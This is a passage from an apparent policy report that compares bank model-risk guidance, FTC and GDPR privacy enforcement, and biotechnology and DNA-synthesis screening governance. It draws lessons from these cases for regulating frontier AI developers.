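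Officials drew opposite lessons from the growth of nonbank lending. Banking Dive reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited the trillion-dollar private credit market as a sign that regulators had overburdened banks. Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chair, noted that some nonbank lenders had themselves borrowed heavily and were deeply connected to the banking system. If lending moves beyond a norm's reach, a government can relax the norm or extend it to the new lenders. The agencies could relax this norm on their own, but they could not use guidance to bring investment funds under bank supervision.

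The leveraged lending guidance had limited reach while it was in force, and it was later withdrawn. Banks still have a statutory duty to lend prudently, but they no longer have the specific number that the guidance attached to it. The OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025) told examiners to keep checking how banks approve these loans and prepare for losses, using general principles of safe and sound lending.

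### SR 11-7 and the risks of bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, value their investments and estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on the risks of faulty or misused models. The banking industry calls it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted a version in 2017.

SR 11-7 became the usual basis for managing models at large US banks. It called for banks to keep an inventory of their models, test them before use, monitor their performance and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understood the model, were independent of its developers and had enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A frontier developer could apply the same idea by giving its safety testers enough authority to delay a release.

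Few researchers have measured how closely banks followed SR 11-7, but banks had strong reasons to follow it. Federal law lets regulators act against "unsafe or unsound" banking practices through binding orders, fines and the removal of executives. An examiner could use the detailed standards in SR 11-7 to judge how well a bank controlled its models, and could treat poor control as evidence of such a practice.

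On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of the old practices but presents them as principles that each bank should adapt to its own risks. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies had already adopted regulations in 2021 that took a similar position on guidance in general. In a footnote to the new guidance, they kept their power to act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

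Examiners can't criticize a bank just for ignoring the advice on testing models, but they can act if its models are unsafe, and poor testing may be the best evidence of that. A cautious bank may therefore keep following most of the guidance, though one willing to argue has a better chance of resisting an examiner than it would have had in 2011.

The 2026 guidance covers traditional statistical models and other forms of AI, but leaves out generative AI and *agentic* AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies said they left these out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to control the risks of using them, and Sullivan & Cromwell stress that the general expectations for risk management still apply. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks must work out many of the answers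 for themselves, particularly for agents. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about generative and agentic AI, but had not yet done so in July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Regulators took 15 years to replace a central guidance document, even though guidance is supposed to be fast, and the replacement left out the technology that was changing fastest. Their caution is understandable, since detailed advice could soon have been wrong. But they could have written something without new powers from Congress, because the statutes on unsafe practices apply whatever technology a bank uses. The delay came from the agencies' own uncertainty, which a new statute would not have removed.

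### Britain's principles before the crisis

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks under a statute passed in 2000. Along with many detailed rules, the FSA had a short list of broad principles, such as a duty to keep adequate financial resources. These principles were binding, and the FSA could punish a firm for breaking one. They were standards, in the terms used earlier, so the British case tests open-ended hard law rather than soft law.

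Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets, suffered a run in September 2007, and the government nationalized it the following February. In March 2009, the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, published *The Turner Review*, a wide-ranging account of what had gone wrong. The review rejected the popular label "light touch" as a caricature, but the philosophy it described was close to that label. The FSA had believed that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers were better placed than regulators to judge the risks of its business.

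Supervisors checked whether a bank had the right committees, systems and reporting procedures, and paid less attention to whether its strategy was dangerous. When a bank proposed someone for a senior risk job, supervisors looked for past misconduct and mostly left the bank to judge the person's technical skill. They also monitored banks one at a time, so they missed the danger of many banks making the same bet.

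Turner separately criticized the FSA's handling of Northern Rock, where supervisors had failed to meet the agency's own professional standards, with significant lapses in basic management. This supports the defense that the principles were sound and poor supervision was to blame. A duty to keep adequate financial resources was broad enough to let the FSA object to risky funding. The Financial Services Research Forum's *The Turner Review on the Global Banking Crisis* likewise questioned whether Britain needed more prescriptive regulation.

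The defense is only partly convincing. The FSA admitted that even where its staff met their own standards, they had not pushed hard enough for changes to risky businesses. This fits Black's warning that principles are hard to enforce, since an official who objected had to argue that the bank's judgment was wrong, which took more courage than enforcing a fixed limit on short-term borrowing would have.

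Turner's remedy was mainly better supervision. The FSA was changing day-to-day supervision by hiring 280 more staff, shortening the maximum gap between full reviews of the most important firms from three years to two, and telling supervisors to judge business strategies as well as procedures. The review also proposed tougher capital and liquidity requirements, and Professional Adviser's *FSA signals move away from principles approach* reported it as a turn toward rules.

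British law already covered the banks, imposed duties on them and gave the FSA access to information. The main weakness was the remedy, which the law provided but which had little effect because supervisors were slow to use it. A government could therefore answer yes to all five questions when it passes a law and still end up with weak regulation.

### Did the type of regulation cause the failures?

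It is hard to blame the crisis on voluntary supervision or broad principles, because American commercial banks operated under detailed statutory rules and had regular examinations, yet IndyMac and Washington Mutual still failed in 2008. Cox acknowledged that risk models throughout the US banking industry had left out a mortgage collapse on the scale that occurred. The SEC had borrowed its approach to capital from bank regulation, so putting Bear Stearns under the Federal Reserve in 2004 might have changed less than Cox's criticism of voluntary programs implies.

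The FSA compared bank supervision in four countries and found no clear link between supervisory style and success. In the United States, the OCC alone had more than 30 staff on site at any time at a bank as large as Citibank. A major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors even after Turner's reforms, none of them permanently on site. Yet the American system had been no better than the British one at preventing failures. Spain supervised intensively, while Canada's approach was closer to Britain's, and both countries had so far suffered less from the banking crisis.

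Turner suspected that a few specific measures mattered more. Spain made banks build up reserves in good times to cover future losses. Canada limited banks' leverage and required insurance on mortgages when the buyer put down less than 20% of the price. Subprime loans made up about 2.5% of the Canadian mortgage market, compared with around 20% of new US mortgages at the peak in 2006. These measures were closer to rules than to principles, and they worked without anyone having to predict a crisis.

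This is suggestive, but four countries are too few to settle the question, and their housing markets and banking industries differed in other ways. US bank regulators also had a leverage limit, which did not prevent the crisis. The comparison is more useful for ruling out simple explanations, and it gives little support to the idea that more inspectors or more rules would have been enough. It also doesn't show that voluntary supervision works as well as binding law, because none of the four countries relied on voluntary supervision for its ordinary banks.

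### Applying the cases to AI developers

A US bank needs a charter to operate and deposit insurance to attract ordinary savers, and it can borrow from the central bank in an emergency. Regulators can attach conditions to all three. Frontier AI developers don't depend on a US regulator in these ways, so they would have much less reason than banks did to follow a version of SR 11-7.

Frontier AI developers are in a position closer to that of the investment banks in 2004, because the government relies on arrangements they can leave. The SEC had one advantage over today's AI officials, since it could offer firms relief from a binding capital rule in exchange for supervision. The federal government has no general safety rule for frontier models that it could relax in the same way.

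Congress could create a similar inducement by shielding developers from state AI laws if they accept federal supervision, but the SEC program shows the risk in the terms of such a deal. The investment banks got more favorable capital treatment immediately, and the SEC approved four of the five before it had finished inspecting them. The supervision they accepted in return was weak. A safer arrangement would withhold the benefit until an agency had completed its checks, and would let the agency revoke it.

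The movement of leveraged lending to nonbanks is harder to apply to frontier AI. An investment fund could easily make a loan that a bank declined, but a company can't take over frontier development as easily, because it would need enormous computing power and rare expertise. Customers can switch quickly, though, so if careful developers refuse certain requests, users may turn to a model from a company outside the agreement. A rule for the largest developers could therefore work well against dangers that arise during training, but poorly against misuse that doesn't require the most capable models.

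Passing a safety test may also mean less in AI than it did in banking. The SEC could measure Bear Stearns' liquid assets in dollars and track them daily, but they still gave false comfort because the test left out the crisis that happened. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are much less settled. If developers use similar tests, they could all miss the same danger, just as banks and their regulators shared a mistaken view of mortgages. That is a reason to let regulators demand new tests when they see a problem, even from a company that has passed the existing ones.

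Bank regulators already have a limited way to examine how developers' products work in practice. They can question banks about the AI systems those banks buy, and a 1962 law lets them examine some services that outside companies perform for banks. If a bank uses a frontier model for such a service, examiners may be able to look at the developer's part in it. But the examination would cover only the service to the bank, not the developer's decision to release the model to everyone else.

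## Case histories from data protection

Bank examiners could fall back on statutes about safe banking, but when Americans began shopping online in the 1990s, no general federal statute governed how websites handled the names, addresses and card numbers they collected. The FTC had only its broad power over unfair or deceptive practices, and it spent several years urging the industry to regulate itself. Europe instead passed broad data protection laws, which regulators there now apply to AI.

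### The FTC's surveys of websites

The FTC judged websites by four principles that government bodies had developed since 1973:

- Notice: the site tells people what it collects and how it uses it.
- Choice: people can refuse uses that go beyond the original transaction.
- Access: people can see the data about them and correct it.
- Security: the site takes reasonable steps to protect the data.

In March 1998, 40 FTC staff members searched 1,402 commercial sites, divided into six samples. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) reported that 92% of the main random sample collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. About 2% of the sites collecting data had a full privacy policy. The most popular sites did much better, perhaps partly because their owners knew from press reports that the FTC would check them.

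| Survey | Sites | Posted any privacy disclosure | Addressed all four principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC 1998, main random sample | 674 | 14% | One site |
| FTC 1998, most popular sites | 111 | 71% | Five sites |
| Georgetown University 1999, random sample | 361 | 66% | 10% |
| FTC 2000, random sample | 335 | 88% | 20% |
| FTC 2000, most popular sites | 91 | 100% | 42% |

(The 1998 figures in the last column are the nearest equivalent, and the 2000 figures cover only sites that collected identifying information.)

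The FTC sought legislation sooner for children's data than for everyone else's. Of 212 children's sites in the 1998 survey, 89% collected personal information from children and only three required a parent's consent first. The agency immediately asked Congress for a children's privacy law, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) four months later. For everyone else, a majority of commissioners recommended in the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999) that the industry get more time, after the Georgetown survey had found many more privacy disclosures.

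The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) counted privacy notices and also examined their content. A site could get credit for a disclosure just by posting "This is a Secure Order Form", so the rise to 88% meant less than it seemed. Only 41% of the random sample met the basic standards for notice and choice. The industry relied mainly on privacy seals for enforcement. These were badges for sites that accepted outside monitoring, but only 8% of the sample displayed one.

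The FTC's commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a general privacy statute. The majority praised the leading companies but concluded that self-regulation could not make the rest of the market follow them. The FTC also generally couldn't require companies to make privacy promises. The majority wanted a statute that set out the four principles in broad, technology-neutral terms and let an agency fill in the details by regulation.

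The surveys were weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. In 2000, the FTC surveyed only sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, whereas the main 1998 sample included much smaller ones, so some of the improvement may reflect the change in sample. Both surveys also recorded sites' stated practices, which may have differed from their actual ones. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (2000) called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the change of policy unwarranted. Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, argued in his statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that more notices might not leave consumers better informed, because inconsistent claims could confuse them. He favored a narrower law on disclosure.

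Congress never passed the general law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing laws. A House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it never reached the full House, partly because Californians objected that it would displace their state's law.

### Settlements that companies treat as law

By 2000, most busy websites made privacy promises, which gave the FTC something to enforce. It brought cases against companies that broke them, and later against companies whose security it considered unfair to consumers, even if they had broken no promise. Almost all of the companies settled. A typical settlement required the company to set up a security or privacy program, have outsiders assess it regularly, and keep records for the FTC, often for 20 years.

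Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that these settlements came to work like *common law*, the body of law that judges build up case by case. Lawyers studied each settlement to predict what the agency would demand next. General ideas about fairness became expectations specific enough to resemble rules, and some applied regardless of what a company's privacy policy said. Solove and Hartzog consider this body of settlements more influential than nearly any American privacy statute.

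The FTC could also adapt its remedies to new technology. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts and any facial recognition models it had built with improperly obtained data. The FTC obtained this remedy although Congress had passed no law on when a company must destroy an AI model.

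A settlement also exposes the company to fines if it later violates the settlement order. Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of the resulting order. The agency could seek that fine only because it had already brought the earlier case.

Critics object that a settlement shows only what one company accepted to end a case. The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* argues that more than 50 data security settlements do not amount to common law, because the process behind them differs so much from ordinary litigation. In a common law system, both sides argue before a judge, who explains the decision. In these settlements, the FTC wrote the accusation and negotiated the outcome, and few companies thought the case worth fighting.

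The FTC had a practical reason to proceed this way. In 1975 Congress gave it general power to write consumer protection regulations, but in 1980, after a political fight over how the agency was using that power, Congress added burdensome procedures. According to Szoka (2014), the FTC then abandoned the power. The agency opened a proceeding on commercial surveillance and data security in 2022, but had not published a draft regulation when its leadership changed in 2025.

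### Three court rulings

Wyndham, a hotel group, was one of the few companies to contest the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) charges over data security. Hackers had entered its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen payment card data from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged basic failures, such as easily guessed passwords and card numbers stored as readable text. Wyndham replied that the agency had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies what security the law required.

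In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It held that poor security could be an unfair practice, and that Wyndham needed fair notice only of what the statute might require, not of the agency's detailed interpretation. The ruling was a major victory for the FTC, but it only partly supported the idea of a common law of settlements. The judges agreed with Wyndham that earlier settlement orders did little to show what the law required, since the companies had not admitted breaking it. They found the FTC's published complaints and its security guidebook more helpful.

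A different appeals court ruled against the agency in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). LabMD was a small medical laboratory whose billing manager had installed file-sharing software, which exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered it to create a "reasonable" security program. The court assumed that LabMD's poor security was unfair but threw out the order because it didn't tell the company to do or stop doing anything specific. A judge would have had no clear way to decide whether LabMD had violated it.

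The two rulings mean that an open-ended standard can be clear enough for a statute but too vague for an order against a particular company. The FTC responded by writing more specific security requirements into its orders. A future AI regulator might face the same problem if it ordered a developer to make its safety testing "adequate" without naming the tests the developer had failed to run.

The third case, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), concerned payday loans, but it affected the FTC's consumer protection work generally. For decades, the agency had gone directly to court to recover money from companies that cheated customers. A lower court had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay about $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision the FTC had relied on let courts stop illegal conduct but not order repayment.

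The FTC had built part of its enforcement program on a generous reading of an old statute, and it lost that part in a single decision. It can still recover money by another route, but if a company has not broken a specific regulation, the agency must first complete its own proceedings and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is easier to show for a scam than for careless security. The House passed a bill to restore the lost power in July 2021, but the Senate did not pass it.

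State attorneys general also enforce data protection law, often by investigating together and reaching a joint settlement. In *Settling Data Protection Law*, Dishman (2021) treats this practice as a form of national policymaking in the absence of a comprehensive federal statute.

### Do breach-notification laws reduce harm?

States also legislated where Congress hadn't. California's law requiring companies to tell people about stolen data took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. Because states acted at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with those still without one.

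Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft, which put the figure at 5.7%, describes the method in detail. The researchers used the number of identity theft complaints to the FTC from each of the 50 states in every half-year from 2002 to 2009 (800 observations). They tested whether complaints fell in a state after its law took effect, relative to complaints elsewhere. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, unemployment, income, other fraud and related credit laws.

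The draft's estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The complaints covered all identity theft, including thefts that began with a lost wallet. If breaches caused about a third of identity theft, a 6% fall in the total would mean the laws had prevented nearly a fifth of the thefts they could affect. But many victims never complain to the FTC, and news about breaches could encourage more of them to do so. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting newspaper stories about identity theft, and the result held.

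Later research is less encouraging. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no systematic evidence that they do. According to George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024), the study covered 2005 to 2019 and also found no longer-term fall in the misuse of stolen data. The result on breaches is hard to interpret, because a law that makes companies report breaches will raise the recorded number even if the real number falls. This is less of a problem for the result on misuse.

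Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, suggests that differences in the details of the laws may explain the conflict. Using FTC complaints since 2000, Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a combination of other states weighted to resemble it. Basic notification laws reduced identity theft reports by about 3% to 5%. Provisions requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%. Where companies had to disclose even breaches they considered low-risk, reports rose by about 5%, although some of that increase could come from worried consumers reporting more.

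Public embarrassment may not be the main way these laws work. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied sales at 302 Home Depot stores around September 2014, when the retailer disclosed the theft of 56 million card numbers. They expected angry customers to switch to the rival chain Lowe's where one was nearby, so they compared the 188 stores with a Lowe's within three miles to the 114 without one. They found no sign that customers had switched.

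The sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 10% loss, but the store visits estimate makes a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. The data covered only debit card purchases through one bank, and the comparison would not detect any loss that affected all the stores equally.

Kesari's result on regulators is probably the most useful one for frontier AI. A developer may lose few customers by publishing an incident report, but a regulator that receives the report and has the staff to read it can ask what went wrong and warn other developers.

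### Europe's statute and the opinion on AI models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, when it replaced a 1995 directive. Though called a regulation, it is a statute, like the AI Act. It covers almost any organization that handles personal data about people in the EU, requires a legal basis for each use, and sets broad principles such as fairness and collecting no more data than necessary. National regulators can demand information, order a company to stop using data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

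The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but regulators could still apply it to ChatGPT. In March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, Italy's data protection authority used its broad statutory powers to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, acting faster than most agencies can publish guidance. OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy and restored it about a month later with new privacy information, age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

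National regulators could easily have reached different conclusions about how the GDPR applied to AI. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator, which supervises many large technology companies, therefore asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion. The board consists mainly of the national regulators, and it adopted Opinion 28/2024 about 15 weeks later, on December 17. The opinion dealt with three problems:

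- **When a model is anonymous.** The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The board refused to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A developer has to show that the chance of someone extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant.
- **Whether developers need consent.** The GDPR lets an organization use data without consent for a "legitimate interest". The board accepted that this could cover building and operating AI models. The developer must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that people's rights do not outweigh it. People's reasonable expectations matter, including whether they had made the data public.
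- **What happens after unlawful training.** If the model still contains personal data, the original violation may make later use unlawful too, depending on the case. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer built it. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation. Regulators can impose fines and, in some cases, order the developer to erase the model.

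The opinion gave developers a method of analysis but few firm answers. It left out several difficult subjects, including sensitive data such as health records. National regulators are expected to follow it, and the board can overrule one that does not, but the opinion does not bind courts.

Legislators may still change the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI, subject to safeguards. It also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, partly in response to a recent court ruling. The first change would make developers more certain of a position that regulators had already taken, while the second would reduce what the law covers. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to any amendment, which takes much longer than getting an opinion from the board.

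The board could move quickly because the GDPR already applied to personal data in any technology, but the board had no authority beyond personal data. A model that helps people attack computer networks may be dangerous even if its developer used no personal data, and the board could not have used an opinion on the GDPR to make the developer test for that ability. The EU had to pass the AI Act to impose such a duty.

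### What the GDPR cost

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they calculated that, in the long run, consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps.

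The last figure needs the most caution. Many of the apps that left had few users, so losing them did little direct harm. Most of the estimated loss comes from apps that developers never launched, some of which might have become popular. That estimate depends on assumptions about how well developers can predict success. The GDPR also affected developers around the world at the same time, which left no clean comparison group. Changes in Google's policies could explain some of the departures. Janssen and colleagues did not put a value on the privacy that users gained.

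Other studies found smaller but still considerable effects. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors a week after the GDPR took effect. Websites tended to drop smaller vendors, which increased the relative concentration of the market by 17%. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimated that European companies stored 26% less data than similar American ones two years after the GDPR took effect. Reducing data storage was partly the aim of the law, so this decline isn't purely a drawback.

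These results fit Kaplow's argument that open-ended standards are expensive when many people have to interpret them. A large company can spread the cost of legal advice over millions of customers, while a hobbyist with a free app may give up. An AI law would avoid most of this problem if it applied only to a few frontier developers, but it could repeat the problem if it also covered everyone who builds products on their models.

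### What cases achieved and what needed legislation

With a 1914 statute and its later amendments, the FTC made privacy promises enforceable, established that careless security could be illegal, and changed the behavior of companies it had not brought cases against. But settlements could not give it the powers that Congress granted for children's data or that the EU gave its regulators.

| Power | FTC's general authority | COPPA | GDPR |
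|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to explain how they use data | No general duty | Yes, for data from children under 13 | Yes |
| Fine a first violation | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Set detailed requirements | Regulations only through burdensome extra procedures | Regulations through ordinary notice and comment | Guidelines and opinions, which do not bind courts |
| Recover money for victims | Usually only after a long process, and for plainly dishonest conduct | Yes, in court | Individuals can sue for compensation |

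COPPA shows how much difference a narrow statute can make. Congress specified who had to obtain consent and from whom, and left much of the detail to the FTC. Without needing a new act of Congress, the agency updated its regulation in 2013 to cover photos, location data and identifiers that track a child across websites, and again in 2025 to cover biometric data such as voiceprints.

Case-by-case enforcement also needs a steady supply of cases. The FTC developed its expectations about security from dozens of breaches, most of which were serious for the victims but did not threaten society. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and the worst failures could do too much harm for a regulator to wait and learn from them. An agency regulating frontier AI needs the authority to demand information and require precautions before anyone is harmed. The FTC's general statute lets it demand information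 but not require precautions at that stage.

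## Case histories from biotechnology and medical devices

Biologists began taking precautions against the dangers of genetic engineering before it had hurt anyone and without a statute requiring them to. People have cited their example in debates about new technologies ever since. In 2017, AI researchers met to write principles for their field at Asilomar, the California conference center where the biologists had met.

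### Asilomar and the research guidelines

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing *recombinant DNA*. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and researchers largely complied.

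The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar to decide how the research could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and to postpone the most dangerous ones. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that drew heavily on these principles. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and called for weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They also banned a few kinds of experiment.

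The NIH made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its grants, so for a laboratory that depended on grants, the guidelines were about as hard to ignore as a regulation. Universities had to set up committees to review the work, and a researcher who broke the rules could lose funding. Martin Cline, a Los Angeles doctor, lost funding in 1981 because he had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the necessary approval.

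The NIH had no such power over companies that took no federal money, though it later invited them to register their projects voluntarily. Some local governments went further. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that on the day the NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. In early 1977, the council instead passed an ordinance that applied the guidelines, with some additions, to everyone in the city, including private companies.

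Congress came close to doing something similar for the whole country. By March 1977, members had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Many people expected one to pass. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission to take over from the NIH. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, new evidence made the danger look smaller, and Kennedy withdrew support for his bill in the fall of 1977. None of the bills became law.

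Some of the new evidence came from experiments that tested the original fears directly. NIH researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. It could do this without going back to Congress, whereas a statute that had fixed the 1976 containment levels would have kept them in force until Congress amended it. (Kennedy's commission could have relaxed its own rules too, so legislation would not necessarily have had this effect.)

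Supporters of self-governance can fairly point out that the scientists raised the alarm themselves, accepted a delay and produced norms that changed with the evidence. Historians such as Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky are more critical, partly because the organizers limited the meeting to laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* adds that the Asilomar principles were meant for academic research, and that standards for the biotechnology industry's products came later.

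The scientists were also under legal pressure throughout. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them they might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* describes the threats of regulation and the public outcry that followed Berg's warning. While Congress was considering the bills, the NIH and the universities had a strong incentive to show that the guidelines were working.

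The good safety record is limited evidence that the guidelines worked, because the danger turned out to be small. If the bacteria had been as dangerous as some feared, one careless company could have caused an epidemic even if every grant holder had obeyed the guidelines. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on precautions early and that a funder can enforce them. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI developers, who are funded mainly by investors and customers rather than by a public funder that can insist on safety.

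### Old statutes for engineered crops

By the 1980s, companies wanted to sell engineered products and plant engineered crops outdoors, which NIH had not anticipated when it wrote its guidelines. In June 1986, the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided these products among agencies under laws that Congress had mostly passed for other purposes. The government reasoned that an engineered product is not inherently riskier than a conventional one, so existing law should usually suffice.

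The FDA regulated drugs and food. The Environmental Protection Agency used the pesticide laws to regulate microbes that kill pests, and it treated some other engineered microbes as new "chemical substances". The Agriculture Department regulated crops under its authority over plant pests, which are organisms that damage plants. This division of responsibility let companies bring products to market without waiting for Congress, and American farmers were planting engineered crops on millions of acres by the late 1990s.

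Some of the old laws did not fit the new products well. The FDA treated the altered DNA in an animal as a drug, and it took about two decades to approve a fast-growing salmon. The Agriculture Department's regulation, issued in 1987, covered an engineered plant mainly if its developer used material from a plant pest. Early developers usually did, because a bacterium that causes tumors in plants is good at carrying genes into them. Once developers had other methods, they could avoid the regulation. In 2011, the department decided that the regulation did not cover a herbicide-resistant grass from the lawn-care company Scotts, which had used no plant pest to make it. The decision did not depend on whether the resistance might turn the grass into a weed.

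The plant pest test was a proxy for risk that worked only while developers used a particular method. Compute thresholds for AI could fail in the same way if developers learn to build dangerous models with less training compute. Revising such a test requires a new regulation, which the Agriculture Department was slow to write. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the department announced in 2004 that it would revisit its regulation, proposed a new one in 2008 and finished the revision in May 2020.

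The 2020 regulation exempted some plants with changes that conventional breeding could have produced. It also kept the department's authority over harmful weeds separate from its rules on engineered plants. Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture* explains that an engineered plant counted as a regulated weed only if the ordinary version of the plant did too. Farm and environmental groups sued in 2021, arguing that the department had effectively given up oversight.

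On December 2, 2024, Judge James Donato ruled that the department had acted arbitrarily, as Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024) reported. A later *Order re Mootness* records that he vacated the regulation going forward and sent the matter back to the department. The department returned to its older system and reopened the application processes between January and March 2025, according to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, a notice from APHIS, the department's plant health agency. Permits issued before the ruling remained valid.

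The ruling shows a different danger from the one in *Loper Bright*. The court sent the regulation back for reconsideration without finding that the department lacked power over engineered plants. The regulation had taken 16 years to write and stayed in force for four and a half, so clear statutory authority does not guarantee that a regulation will last.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can now send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. A malicious customer could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. Companies can guard against this by *screening*, which means comparing each order with sequences from known pathogens and checking who the customer is.

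DNA synthesis is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI. Both technologies have enormous benefits and could help someone cause a disaster. For both, safety measures cost money in a competitive market, and one careless supplier can undo the precautions of the rest.

DNA companies began screening before the government asked them to. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), they hoped to reduce the risk of misuse and head off badly designed laws. They already had one example, a 2004 statute that made it a serious crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission but defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the one used in the smallpox vaccine. Companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a felony. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended repealing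 the provision.

Competition soon made the industry's own standards harder to maintain. Careful screening required human experts to review suspicious matches, which became harder to afford as the price of DNA fell. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automated check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already screened more thoroughly, and the two manufacturers withdrew the plan within months. They then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium with three other companies, and its members agreed to keep human review. Peer pressure prevented the weaker standard from taking over, at least among companies that cared about their reputation.

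The US health department issued voluntary guidance in October 2010. Officials had preferred guidance to legislation because they could update it as the science changed and would not need a new regulatory apparatus. But they did not finalize a revision until 2023. A White House review begun in 2018 stalled, and the health department started again in 2020. The consortium updated its own protocol in 2017 and 2020, so the industry adapted faster than the government in this case.

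The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, and a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organization, found that compliance with the guidance was widespread. In 2024, however, researchers at MIT reported that most of the suppliers they tested had filled orders that effective screening should have stopped. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) notes that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

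A high market share is a poor measure of safety here, because a malicious customer needs only one supplier that doesn't check properly. The share of companies that screen well is a better measure. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio still wants wide coverage, and in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) it aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

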